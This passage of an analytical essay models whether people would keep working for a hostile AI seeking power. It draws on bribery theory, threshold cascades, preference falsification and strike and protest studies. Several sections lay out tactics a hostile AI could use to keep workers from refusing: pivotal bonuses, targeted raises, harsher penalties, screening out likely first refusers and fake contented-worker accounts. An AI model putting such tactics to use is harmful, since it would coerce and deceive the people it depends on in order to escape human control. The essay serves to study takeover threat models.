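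The workers have a real chance of the better outcome. Now suppose the AI keeps the $1 wage but promises *V* plus $1 to anyone who turns out to be pivotal, meaning that exactly 60 people worked and this person was one of them.

| How many of the other 99 work | Result of working | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | $1 | nothing |
| Exactly 59 | (*V* + $1) − *V* = $1 | nothing |
| 60 or more | $1 − *V* | −*V* |

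Working is $1 better in every row, so all 100 work. Nobody is then pivotal, and the AI wins after paying $100 in total. If *V* is $10 million, the workers have together accepted $1 billion of harm in exchange for $100. If the AI could offer only flat wages, it would have to pay 60 people a little over $10 million each, or about $600 million, to be sure of winning.

Unenforced promises among the workers would not help, as Dal Bó pointed out for voters. A worker who hears the other 99 swear to refuse still earns a dollar by going in. Dal Bó noted that voters could protect themselves with binding contracts that made those who took the bribe pay those who didn't, though such contracts require money and a means of enforcement. Workers could use a related device, a conditional pledge, which binds people only once enough others have joined.

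His usual protection against bribery, the secret ballot, does not carry over to employment. It stops the developer from seeing who voted yes, so she cannot pay for decisive votes, but an employer has to know who came to work. According to Chan, real employers can often offer only contracts that depend on each person's own actions, and a contract that depends on other people's choices would be far more powerful. An AI that gave its workers instructions through earpieces would have an exact record of who worked.

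The trick could be more expensive if the AI can't do without particular workers. Dal Bó's result fails when the decision must be unanimous, because then every yes vote is decisive. If the AI needed all ten of the engineers who could run its chip factory, each would be decisive, and it would owe each of them the full *V*.

The other cost comes from the work itself. Suppose that working for the AI costs each person $5,000 in guilt or in the contempt of neighbors, whether or not the AI wins. That cost doesn't cancel, so the AI must now pay all 100 workers a little over $5,000 each, or about $500,000 altogether. In this example, the $5,000 of shame multiplies the AI's total payment by 5,000, while the $10 million of fear adds nothing to it. The discomfort that Kuran described may therefore affect an employer's costs more than its workers' fear does.

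In an even harsher scheme, the employer threatens anyone who refuses with the worst punishment it can inflict. Segal found that a party able to make each deal depend on everyone's answers would combine such threats with the outcome that maximizes the total gain. He doubted that schemes making every individual pivotal would work in large groups, where a few people always fail to respond by accident. If one worker in 10,000 misses a shift through illness, a workforce of a million has about 100 people missing every day, so a scheme triggered by a single absence would be triggered daily. Accidental absences are less of a problem for the bonus. If each of the 100 workers had a 10 percent chance of being ill, about 90 would turn up, and the chance of exactly 60 turning up would be practically zero.

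### Would anyone believe it?

The bonus must make up for the loss in the middle row of the table, and money can't do this if the AI's victory kills the worker. The worker can't leave the money to children who die too. The AI might pay at once and leave the worker some years to spend it, but the $10 million figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and few would sell their lives for it. Without the bonus, the worker whose presence decides the outcome earns $1 and dies if they work, so they are better off refusing. The outcome in which 59 people work is then possible again.

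So does the outcome in which everyone works. A worker who expects 80 colleagues to turn up will still take the dollar. A self-interested worker who is unsure of the turnout needs a wage above *V* multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. If every turnout among the other 99, from 0 to 99, is equally likely, that chance is one in 100, and the wage must exceed $100,000. In a workforce of a million that needs half its members, the chance is one in a million, and any wage above $10 is enough. An AI with many workers could therefore manage without the bonus, and would mainly need it for small groups.

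The promise is also hard to believe for workers the AI does not mean to kill. If exactly 60 people worked, all 60 would be pivotal, and the AI would owe about $600 million just when it had won. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps her word, arguing that a corporation dealing with one legislature after another would want a reputation for paying. But a hostile AI that is becoming self-sufficient will eventually have its last workforce, and after that it will have no use for a good reputation with workers.

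The largest debt it would honor before then depends on how long it expects to need people. Suppose each worker earns it $50 a day more than their wage, and every day there is a 1 percent chance that it will stop needing workers. The future profit from one worker is $50 × 99, or $4,950 on average. If breaking its word would make everyone quit, the AI would pay a debt of up to $4,950 per worker and default on anything larger. Even if it expected to depend on people for ten years, the limit would be about $182,000, far below a $10 million bonus. The limit is lower if it can replace those who quit.

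If everyone knows the exact date on which the AI will stop needing people, even small debts become doubtful:

1. On the last day, the AI gains nothing by paying wages in the evening, so nobody will work that day without money in hand.
2. Workers will insist on this however the AI has behaved before. On the day before, it therefore has no good name to protect and no reason to pay in the evening either.
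3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

Few people would reason back that far, and the AI would probably keep the date vague. But workers don't need the full argument to distrust a pension that pays out after the AI has stopped needing anyone.

A technician who serves the AI in the hope of protection afterwards is relying on a promise that becomes less reliable as the AI gets closer to not needing technicians. Every robot the technician helps build brings that point closer. The technician's best plan is to stay necessary by working slowly, keeping know-how private and training no replacement. As that point approached, supporters who had joined for a place in the new order would have less and less reason to work well, and an AI that understood this would have less reason to recruit them with promises.

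A promise could still bind an AI that cared about keeping its word, and Karnofsky included sincere promises among the ways AIs might win allies. But workers who already know their employer is hostile would need some way to tell whether its promises are sincere.

Paying cash on the day avoids nearly all of these problems. Workers paid by the hour risk losing at most an hour's wage, and they don't need to predict what the AI will do next year. But if shopkeepers also expected money to become worthless once the AI took over, they might stop accepting it early, and the AI would have to pay in food, fuel or medicine. Still, a worker with rent due on Friday is unlikely to turn down cash because the same employer's pension plan is a lie. If workers don't believe its promises, the AI loses its cheapest way of making sure that everyone works, but it can still pay an ordinary wage and rely on each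 worker expecting others to accept it.

### People who already take jobs from software

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, offers a little evidence on how much assurance people want before working for an unknown employer. The platform holds the client's money in escrow until the task is finished. Mehta and Deshkumar found that this protected workers less than it seemed to. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled.

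One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent in a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid, so the requester gained a follower before it owed anything. Tens of thousands of people had still applied, even without cash on the day. The total is 50,953 in the study's text but 29,953 in one of its tables. Applicants may not have known how rarely anyone got paid.

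It is also unclear how many of the employers were AIs. Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7 percent) came through channels meant for software, and the rest came through the ordinary website. People can use the software channels and programs can use the website, so the true share of AI employers could be higher or lower. Some accounts behaved like programs, including one that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. The share from software channels was highest in the first few days and fell to about 24 percent after the first week.

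The researchers sorted the suspicious listings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places and people, fake social media activity, getting around login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. Some listings drew many applications, including the only one for getting around login checks, which had 79. Some applicants may have applied knowing that the work was improper, but the listings described the task but not its purpose, so others could easily have missed this. Unlike the hostile AI's workers, no applicant had reason to think that the employer wanted to harm them.

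## Thresholds: when a few refusals become many

In the examples so far, each worker chose once, guessing what the others would do. Workers at a real plant could wait to see how many others refused first. One might leave once ten colleagues had, a threshold of ten, while the person next to them stayed until half the shift had left. How far a few early refusals spread would depend on how many workers there were at each threshold.

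The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example was a riot, but he listed strikes among other uses of the model because being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially in an insecure job. He therefore expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

### A crowd of a hundred

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

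Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join until at least two people are rioting, so the riot ends there. He remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens, though 99 of the 100 people were the same. Likewise, if one worker out of 100 stopped working for the AI, nobody could tell from that whether the other 99 were loyal or were each waiting for a few more people to stop.

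The same reasoning works for any group. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have refused by day *t*. Everyone who finds that share large enough refuses by the next day, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops at a share *r* where *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone willing to refuse at that level has already done so.

Thresholds spaced evenly from 0 to 99 are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. He kept that average fixed and raised the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread around it. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

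Applying the rule day by day to a large workforce shows how the jump happens. The average threshold is 25 percent in both columns of the table.

| Day | Share refusing, standard deviation 12 | Share refusing, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 4% | 16% |
| 9 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 11 | 4% | 94% |
| 12 | 4% | 100% |

The two workforces look much alike for the first few days, and then the one with the wider scatter of thresholds walks out almost entirely within 72 hours. The wider scatter helps by adding people with very low thresholds, who start the walkout. It also adds people with very high thresholds, but nearly everyone else has left by the time those thresholds are reached.

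The workforce that stalls at 4 percent also has a tipping point, just under 9 percent. If an accident at the plant or another outrage pushed refusals from 4 percent to 9 percent, everyone else would eventually refuse too. If it pushed them only to 8 percent, they would fall back to 4 percent.

### What sets a worker's threshold

Granovetter defined a threshold as the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for a particular person. He took thresholds as given, but a little arithmetic shows where a worker's might come from. Let

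- *w* be the AI's wage,
- *o* be what the worker could earn elsewhere,
- *m* be the moral cost of helping an enemy, including guilt and the contempt of neighbors, and
- *P* be the penalty for refusing alone.

Suppose the risk of punishment shrinks evenly as more people refuse, so that a lone refuser expects the whole penalty and someone who refuses along with everyone else expects none. When a share *x* of the others has refused, the worker joins them if

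*m* ≥ (*w* − *o*) + *P* × (1 − *x*).

The threshold is the value of *x* at which the two sides are equal:

threshold = 1 − (*m* − (*w* − *o*)) / *P*.

The harm from the AI's victory does not affect a worker's choice here either. A worker whose moral cost is smaller than the pay they would lose never refuses, even if everyone else has. A worker whose moral cost exceeds the lost pay plus the full penalty refuses even if no one else does. Only the workers in between respond to what others do.

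Suppose the AI pays $30,000 a year, the next best job pays $20,000 and the penalty is $10,000. Someone who would need $15,000 a year to make up for the guilt has a threshold of 1 − $5,000 / $10,000, or 50 percent. Now take 100 workers who would need amounts running from $20,000 down to $10,100 in steps of $100. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 percent, as in Granovetter's square, so all of them eventually refuse.

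### Paying the first refuser to stay

The AI can stop this with a raise of $100 a year, a third of one percent of the wage. Each extra $100 raises every worker's threshold by one percentage point. The worker most inclined to refuse now needs one other person to refuse first, and no one will, so nobody refuses. Nearly all of the workers would still prefer to refuse if the others did.

Raising everyone's pay by $100 costs the AI $10,000 a year. It could get the same result by paying the extra $100 only to the most reluctant worker. But then a mass walkout would start if the other workers wrongly believed that even one person was refusing. A cautious AI would want a wider margin, and paying only a few people would still save it a great deal.

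| What the AI does | Yearly cost | Refusals needed to start a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | None |
| Pays everyone $100 more | $10,000 | 1 |
| Pays the most reluctant worker $100 more | $100 | 1 |
| Pays everyone $1,000 more | $100,000 | 10 |
| Pays the ten most reluctant workers between $100 and $1,000 more | $5,500 | 10 |
| Doubles the penalty for refusing | $0, if nobody refuses | 50 |

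The general raise of $1,000 does have one advantage for the AI. The ten workers with the lowest moral costs would now stay even if the other 90 left. If the AI needed only ten people, the raise would be enough.

Doubling the penalty takes the fewest resources of these changes, because the AI doesn't have to punish anyone if everyone obeys. But the AI must be able to hurt people who stop working for it.

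To give raises only to the reluctant few, the AI must know who they are, which is harder when workers hide their opinions. If it gave raises to those who complained, others would have a reason to complain too.

The AI may not need to do much, though, because workers partly sort themselves. Anyone with a threshold of zero would turn down a job with a known enemy or leave in the first week. After a year, the workforce therefore consists mostly of people who will refuse only if others do. A cascade can then start only if something changes, such as the wage, the jobs available elsewhere or how guilty people feel.

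### Larger workforces

A result that depends on one person out of 100 looks too delicate to be much use in predicting what a million workers would do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, argued that much of this delicacy comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They ran computer simulations in which a person with a threshold of *T* percent, seeing *L* percent of the group take part, joins with probability

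1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (*T* − *L*))).

Someone whose threshold is far above the current level almost never joins, and someone whose threshold equals it joins half the time. On average, people act against their thresholds about 3 percent of the time.

Macy and Evtushenko first simulated 100 groups of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, nearly everyone ended up taking part in about a quarter of the groups, and the cascade failed in the rest. When people's choices were slightly random, all the groups reached full participation within about 25 rounds, and groups of 1,000 did so in about ten. The randomness made little difference in groups of ten, because a smaller group has fewer chances for somebody to act out of turn and fill a gap that would otherwise stop the cascade. The random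 acts never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

Under this rule, the AI's $100 payment to the most reluctant worker has very little effect, because it lowers that worker's chance of refusing in the first round only from 50 to 45 percent.

Randomness can't always bring refusals up to the threshold, however. If all of a million workers had a threshold of 25 percent, the same formula implies that fewer than 1 percent would be refusing at any time. That is far too few to bring in the rest, so refusals would stay at that level more or less indefinitely. A large workforce may therefore be predictable, but the predictable outcome can be either mass refusal or continued work.

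Whether a larger workforce helps also depends on whether workers need a fixed number of others to leave with them or a share of the workforce. Someone who would leave with 25 others can easily find them among a million people. But someone who fears being fired until the AI can no longer replace those who leave may need a quarter of the workforce to join.

An AI could also keep its workers in small, separate groups, some of which might by chance have nobody willing to refuse first. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which thresholds are spread evenly. About 37 percent of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent would contain one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half would end with at most one rioter.

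Refusals by friends may carry more weight than refusals by strangers. Suppose a worker will refuse once 50 percent of people have, and 48 of 100 have done so. If friends count double and 15 of the worker's 20 friends are among the 48, the weighted share of refusals is 52.5 percent and the worker joins. In Granovetter's simulations of the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, however, adding friendships usually broke the chain and left a single rioter, because the people next in line often weren't friends with anyone already rioting.

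### Does refusing get safer as more people refuse?

The formula for a worker's threshold assumed that the penalty shrinks as more people refuse. The writer Tom Slee doubts this. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee 2012) points out that a government can ignore a small protest but not a large one, and that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. Slee thought people might join large protests because large protests matter more. Granovetter had also allowed for risk that grows with the crowd. He described a cautious person who joins a riot when 50 percent of the crowd is taking part and leaves at 90 percent for fear of official reprisals. If many people were like that, participation could swing up and down without settling.

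The case for safety in numbers is stronger for strikes. The usual penalty is dismissal, and an employer that can easily replace ten people may be unable to replace half its workforce. If the AI killed or imprisoned the strikers, it would lose the labor it was trying to keep. But it could punish the first few strikers very harshly as an example, and a cascade depends on them.

Slee also complained more broadly that cascade models leave out whatever is hard to express as a network of individuals, including organizations, symbols, shared identity and the difficulty of establishing trust. A union can pay strikers, pick a date and shame strikebreakers, all of which would change the thresholds that Granovetter takes as given. The thresholds in a real workforce would therefore partly reflect how well someone had organized it, though this doesn't make the model wrong.

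### Strike waves in Chicago and Paris

Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so most of the evidence is indirect. In *Strikes as Forest Fires*, Biggs (2005) used government records of 341 strikes in Chicago from 1881 to 1886 and 469 in Paris from 1890 to 1899. Trade unions were small and fragile then, and strikes depended on ordinary workers deciding to join.

In both cities strike sizes followed a power law, with very many small strikes and a few enormous ones. A strike under way in Chicago had about a 53 percent chance of at least doubling the number of firms involved, however many it had already reached. Most strikes therefore stayed small, but about one in 200 would be expected to reach 300 firms. In Paris only 15 percent of strikes spread beyond one firm, compared with 38 percent in Chicago, but those that did had a 65 percent chance of doubling.

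Biggs also grouped the Chicago strikes into waves, each made up of strikes that began on consecutive days. Four-fifths of the 163 waves consisted of a single strike. The largest, in early May 1886, had 115 strikes over nine days and involved more than 60 percent of that year's strikers. Economic and political conditions don't account for it, since statistical models based on them predict that 1886 would be an average year for strikes in the United States. Yet the largest wave fitted the same distribution as the small ones, which suggests that the same process could have produced both.

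Biggs proposed that strikes spread in two ways. Within a group of workers, each additional striker raises the hope of winning, lowers the risk of dismissal and makes strikebreaking more shameful. Between groups, news of a strike leads other workers to consider striking and suggests that victory is possible. He cited Conell and Cohn, who found that even a defeated strike made other strikes more likely.

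The forest fires in his title come from a simple computer model. Trees grow at random on a grid, and occasionally a spark lands on one and burns every tree connected to it. The sizes of these fires also follow a power law. But large fires are far more common in the model, relative to small ones, than large strikes are in the records, and Biggs did not claim that the resemblance proves strikes spread by example. He did rule out the alternative that each strike took in a whole industry, because the sizes of Chicago's industries followed a different distribution.

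His data also give little support to the idea of a single tipping point for a city. If the chance of doubling stays the same at every size, there is no level above which a strike is sure to take off. Inside a single firm the pattern was closer to all or nothing, and in more than four-fifths of the strikes the entire workforce stopped. Some of those workers may have had no choice, since a firm that lost key workers might have had to close.

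The Chicago strikers wanted shorter hours and higher wages from employers they intended to go back to, and most had accepted defeat by the end of May. People who refused to work for a hostile AI would give up their wages for good, with no hope of a raise. The 1886 wave also gives some support to Slee. In 1884, two dozen trade unionists with little money or authority gave everyone a date by resolving that the eight-hour day should begin on May 1, 1886.

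### Students who skipped school

Chilean schools provide a more direct test. In 2011, high-school students skipped class on national protest days to demand changes to the education system. *Collective action in networks* (González, 2020) uses attendance records for about 500,000 students on June 16, the first massive protest day. It treats each student's current and past classmates, about 80 people on average, as their network.

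Classmates may behave alike because they are similar or because something happened at their school. To separate these causes from peer influence, González used the fact that some students' classmates had ties to pupils at other schools who had skipped class during an earlier protest. Those pupils' absence could plausibly affect a student only through the classmates.

He found that classmates' absence had little influence until about half of them were away, and the most influence when 60 to 70 percent were. In an earlier version of the paper (González 2018), the influence began at 40 percent. The published pattern is what one would expect if many students had thresholds above one half. But even when nearly all of a student's classmates stayed away, the student's own chance of doing so rose by only about 20 percentage points.

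An influence of that size produces only a small cascade. On average, 100 extra absentees would lead about 20 more students to stay away, those 20 would lead about four more, and the total would level off at roughly 125. González's estimates imply that the students' behavior had only one stable level, so there was no tipping point between low and mass absence.

Missing school resembles refusing work in some ways, since staying away was itself the refusal and it had consequences for the students. Those who skipped school that day went on to miss more classes, ended the year with lower grades and were a third more likely to have to repeat it. But González thought that they had probably seen little harm in missing one day early in the movement, whereas workers would know from the start that they were giving up their pay.

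He also found that the effect was larger in smaller networks and did not depend on whether the area had mobile internet, which suggested to him that pressure to conform mattered more than information. Such pressure may also help explain why the Hong Kong students who learned that turnout would be higher reacted the opposite way. They were responding to a figure about other students in general, whereas the Chileans could see empty desks in their own classrooms.

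*Police Repression and Protest Behavior* (González and Prem, 2021) followed the schoolmates and neighbors of a student killed by a policeman's stray bullet during a large protest. After the killing, these students skipped school to protest less often, but only temporarily. A hostile AI might therefore have to keep punishing people to keep their thresholds for refusing high, though it might also be much better than the police at finding people to punish.

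### Tipping in the laboratory

The popular claim that 25 percent of a group can change the rest comes from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round the computer paired people at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and asked both to type a name for it. Each pair earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

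The researchers then added people who always typed a different name. In five groups, these people made up at most 21 percent of the group, and the old name survived, with an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary participants using the new one at the end. In the other five groups, the share was between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the ordinary participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single additional person typing the new name made the difference between failure and success.

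A quarter of the group can be enough because people judge by the partners they happen to meet. In the researchers' model, each person remembers about a dozen recent encounters and picks the name that would have matched the most partners. If 25 percent of partners use the new name, the chance that most of a person's last 12 partners used it is about 1 in 70. At 20 percent, it is about 1 in 250. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

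Centola and colleagues said that 25 percent is not a universal figure, and there are good reasons not to apply it to a workforce. In their game, the old name is worthless once everyone else has dropped it, so nobody has a reason to keep using it. A wage is still worth having when everyone else has quit, and it may even go up, so workers who mind losing their pay more than they mind helping the AI would not follow a committed minority of any size. The people who pushed the new name also gave up nothing, because they were working for the experimenters, while workers who led a refusal would lose their wage until the others joined them.

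They might also give up just short of success. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that a minority of 24 percent sees very little effect from its efforts and cannot tell how close it is.

The experiment also doesn't depend on which side the committed minority is on. Centola and colleagues noted that organizations and governments can plant people in online discussions, and mentioned research on commenters whom the Chinese government encourages to steer conversations away from grievances. An AI could run many accounts posing as contented workers. These accounts would be less useful where workers can see for themselves who has come in to work.

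*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) came closer to the workers' situation by including a conflict between what people want and what others expect of them. Participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, so each person had to weigh what they would gain by abandoning it against what they would lose by being out of step with the rest. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 percent of the experimental groups.

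When participants could set the penalty for choosing differently from others, they set it too high, and norms that were bad for the group survived. Workers might also penalize one another too heavily. A person who refuses leaves colleagues with extra work and may draw the AI's suspicion onto them, so some of the penalty for refusing could come from people who also want the AI to fail. In the version published in 2021, Andreoni and colleagues reported that measures which gave people a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups abandon a harmful norm. But workers who refused would still lose their wages, even if everyone agreed that refusing was better and colleagues stopped disapproving.

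The people who started the change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more than the others. An employer that screened applicants for those traits could turn away many of its likely first refusers without paying any of them extra to stay.

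## Hidden opposition and hidden willingness to work

A threshold model includes the number of people who have refused, but not what everyone else says. A worker who sounds content may be willing to work for the AI, or may hate it and hide this. Kuran built a theory of revolution around people who hide what they think. He set it out in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applied it to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991), and extended it in the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

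### Choosing a side in public

Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where social or official pressure makes people's public preferences differ from their private ones. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president, gave a well-known example in his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*. A greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but he could get into trouble for not displaying it.

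In Kuran's model, a person chooses which side to support in public by adding up two benefits:

- Reputational utility is what the person gains or loses from others for taking that side. It grows with the number of people on the side, because they offer one another company, support and a sense of importance.
- The utility of integrity is the satisfaction of saying what one believes. It shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one.

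Let *x* measure how strongly a worker privately wants the AI stopped, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let *S* be the share of workers the person expects to oppose the AI openly. To make the model concrete, suppose that reputational utility is 12 times the share of people on the chosen side, and that integrity is worth up to 10. Then

- supporting the AI is worth 12(1 − *S*) + 10(1 − *x*), and
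- opposing it is worth 12*S* + 10*x*.

The worker opposes the AI openly when the second sum is larger, which happens when

*x* > 1.1 − 1.2*S*.

The right-hand side is the switching point, meaning how strongly a worker must oppose the AI in private before opposing it in public. It falls as workers expect more public opposition. If they expect nobody else to speak out, the switching point is 1.1, which is above the top of the scale, so even the worker most opposed to the AI keeps quiet.

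Suppose that, in a group of 100 workers, 30 privately fully support stopping the AI (*x* = 1), 40 strongly support it (0.8), 20 lean towards it (0.6), and 10 side almost entirely with the AI (0.1). In a secret ballot, they would vote 90 to 10 to stop it.

| Share expected to oppose openly | Switching point | Workers who then oppose openly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 8% | 1.004 | 0 |
| 9% | 0.992 | 30 |
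| 30% | 0.74 | 70 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 90 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 100 |

As long as workers expect fewer than about 8 percent to speak out, nobody does, so their expectation is confirmed. If they come to expect 9 percent, the 30 most opposed speak first and everyone else follows in three more steps. The tipping works much as it does in Granovetter's crowd, but an observer who had listened to the workers beforehand would have heard 100 people supporting the AI.

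Kuran measured how close such a group is to upheaval on a scale from 0 to 1. He took the size of the change a revolution would bring and subtracted the jump in expectations needed to start one. This quiet workforce scores about 0.92. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population wants the change as strongly as the scale allows, but nobody asks for it. He concluded that growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself.

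Neither sum includes what the worker would gain if the AI fell. Kuran left this out on purpose, for the same reason as Tullock.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp has evidence against that choice. In surveys from 1990, he found signs that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime, which suggests that some of them did consider the outcome. A worker who overestimated what protest could achieve might refuse to work when Kuran's model predicts silence. But Opp's respondents answered after the protests had succeeded, and they may have remembered being more confident than they were.

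### Iran and eastern Europe

Kuran's main example was Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

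Kuran thought concealment explained much of this. When the Shah founded his own party, four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join it, and many later said they had resented having to. Some senior officials criticized the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution had been restrained in their criticism until the last moment, and some had served in organizations linked to the government.

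In his account, the revolution began largely because repression loosened. The Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to avoid appearing to give in to pressure from President Carter. These popular measures made opposition safer. The invented workforce behaves the same way. If the AI softened its treatment of critics so that the reward for loyalty fell from 12 to 9, the 30 most opposed workers would speak out even if they expected to be alone, and the other 70 would follow. A hostile AI that relaxed its rules to calm its workers could therefore cause the walkout it was trying to prevent.

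In early 1990 Kuran had the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, ask East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually overestimate afterwards how much they knew in advance, so these figures probably understate the surprise.

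Surprise could also mean that experts had misread evidence they already had. Walder (1994) pointed out that scholars were explaining the collapse by economic stagnation, shortages, corruption and cynicism about official ideology, although they had recently treated the same things as signs of communist governments' remarkable stability. People knew about the cynicism but didn't know how many cynics would march if others did.

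### Objections to the theory

Private preferences are hard to observe before a revolution, and, as Kuran himself pointed out, what people say about them afterwards is unreliable. Once a regime has fallen, those who served it have reason to claim that they did so only out of fear, and many people exaggerate how early they turned against it. But Kuran's evidence that Iranians privately resented joining the Shah's party came from accounts of this kind. If a hostile AI were defeated, its former workers would probably also say they had always hated it, even if they hadn't.

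A deeper disagreement is over whether people have settled private preferences to hide. The sociologist Charles Kurzman studied the Iranian Revolution through interviews and eyewitness accounts. In *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory* (1996), he found that the monarchy was not vulnerable by several objective measures, and that Iranians joined the revolution because they thought the opposition had grown strong. These findings fit Kuran's account well. But in his book *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), Kurzman offered an "anti-explanation" centered on the rumors, danger and confusion of the time. On this view, revolutions are inherently unpredictable because people keep changing their guesses about what others will do.

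If Kuran is right, a perfect secret ballot of workers' private preferences, combined with knowledge of the rewards on each side, would let someone work out how near the workforce was to a walkout. The ballot would help much less if Kurzman is right, since many workers would not know what they would do until the day came.

Romania raises different doubts. In late November 1989 the Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader, and a month later he was dead. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, accepted that Romanians hid their views and that expectations about others affected what they did. But he also gave weight to existing organizations and loyalties, the state's response to protest, and the army's withdrawal of support. He concluded that the evidence supported parts of several theories rather than any single one. More than 1,100 people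 died in the revolution, so the number of protesters did not quickly make opposition safe.

Hall also noticed a weakness in very repressive governments. If people believe that a government controls everything, few will risk protest, but its officials come to believe it too and react badly when a protest happens. The Romanian uprising began over the attempted eviction of a Hungarian pastor in the city of Timișoara, which a less centralized state might have settled locally. A hostile AI might not become complacent as officials do, so workers may not have this advantage.

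*Uncivil Society* (2009), by the historian Stephen Kotkin with Jan Gross, explains the 1989 collapse of communism in Eastern Europe mainly by the failure of the communist establishment. Kotkin argues that organized opposition hardly existed outside Poland, and that the ruling elites were politically and economically bankrupt and gave up. If he is right, the crowds mattered partly because the people in charge had stopped believing they could govern. An AI might have no officials who could lose confidence in this way, unless it relied on human managers.

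Kuran answered the charge that his theory predicts nothing by arguing that it predicts revolutions will keep surprising the world as long as people hide their preferences. He defended this claim in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), part of a journal symposium. In the same symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that his own theory of overextended empires had allowed him to foresee the Soviet collapse, although not its date.

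The reply is fair, but both Kuran's theory and Kurzman's predict surprise, so surprise cannot distinguish them. Kuran's theory makes a more specific claim, that private opposition was already widespread when the regime looked secure. Evidence gathered before a revolution could contradict this, and a little such evidence exists for eastern Europe. In the early 1980s, pollsters questioned people visiting the West from five communist countries, and the results suggested that communist parties would have won few votes in a free election. However, people allowed to travel were not typical of their countries.

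Kuran expected better measurement to help with forecasting, but he thought a forecast could change the outcome. An announcement that a government was close to collapse might bring on a revolution, or frighten the government into preventing one. Similarly, a published poll showing that 90 percent of the AI's workers wanted to stop could set off a mass refusal, or lead the AI to prevent one.

The theory has also been difficult to reproduce in detail. Ian Lustick and Dan Miodownik (2020), in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, simulated it on a computer and found that it needed some refinements before it produced the rare but sweeping collapses seen in history. The results depended heavily on how much people knew about what the rest of the population was doing, and especially on what the people who would be next to join could see.

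### Measuring what people hide

Since Kuran wrote, researchers have tried to estimate how many people hide their opposition while a regime is still in power. They usually use a list experiment. A pollster shows a random half of the sample a list of, say, three harmless items and asks how many apply, without asking which. The other half sees the same list with a sensitive item added. If the first group reports an average of 1.5 items and the second reports 2.3, about 80 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive item, but nobody has revealed their own answer.

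Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). Respondents saw lists of politicians and said how many they supported. The researchers estimated that about 80 percent supported Vladimir Putin, less than ten percentage points below the share who said they did when asked directly. They concluded that his popularity was largely genuine.

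Later results from Russia are less clear. For *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* (2022), Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed about 3,000 Russians online in the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 68 percent said they supported the war, while the list experiment put support at 53 percent. Frye and colleagues studied Putin's popularity again in 2023 and found larger gaps between the two methods than in 2015, but also signs that the list experiment itself was producing part of the gap. They warned about relying on list experiments in such countries.

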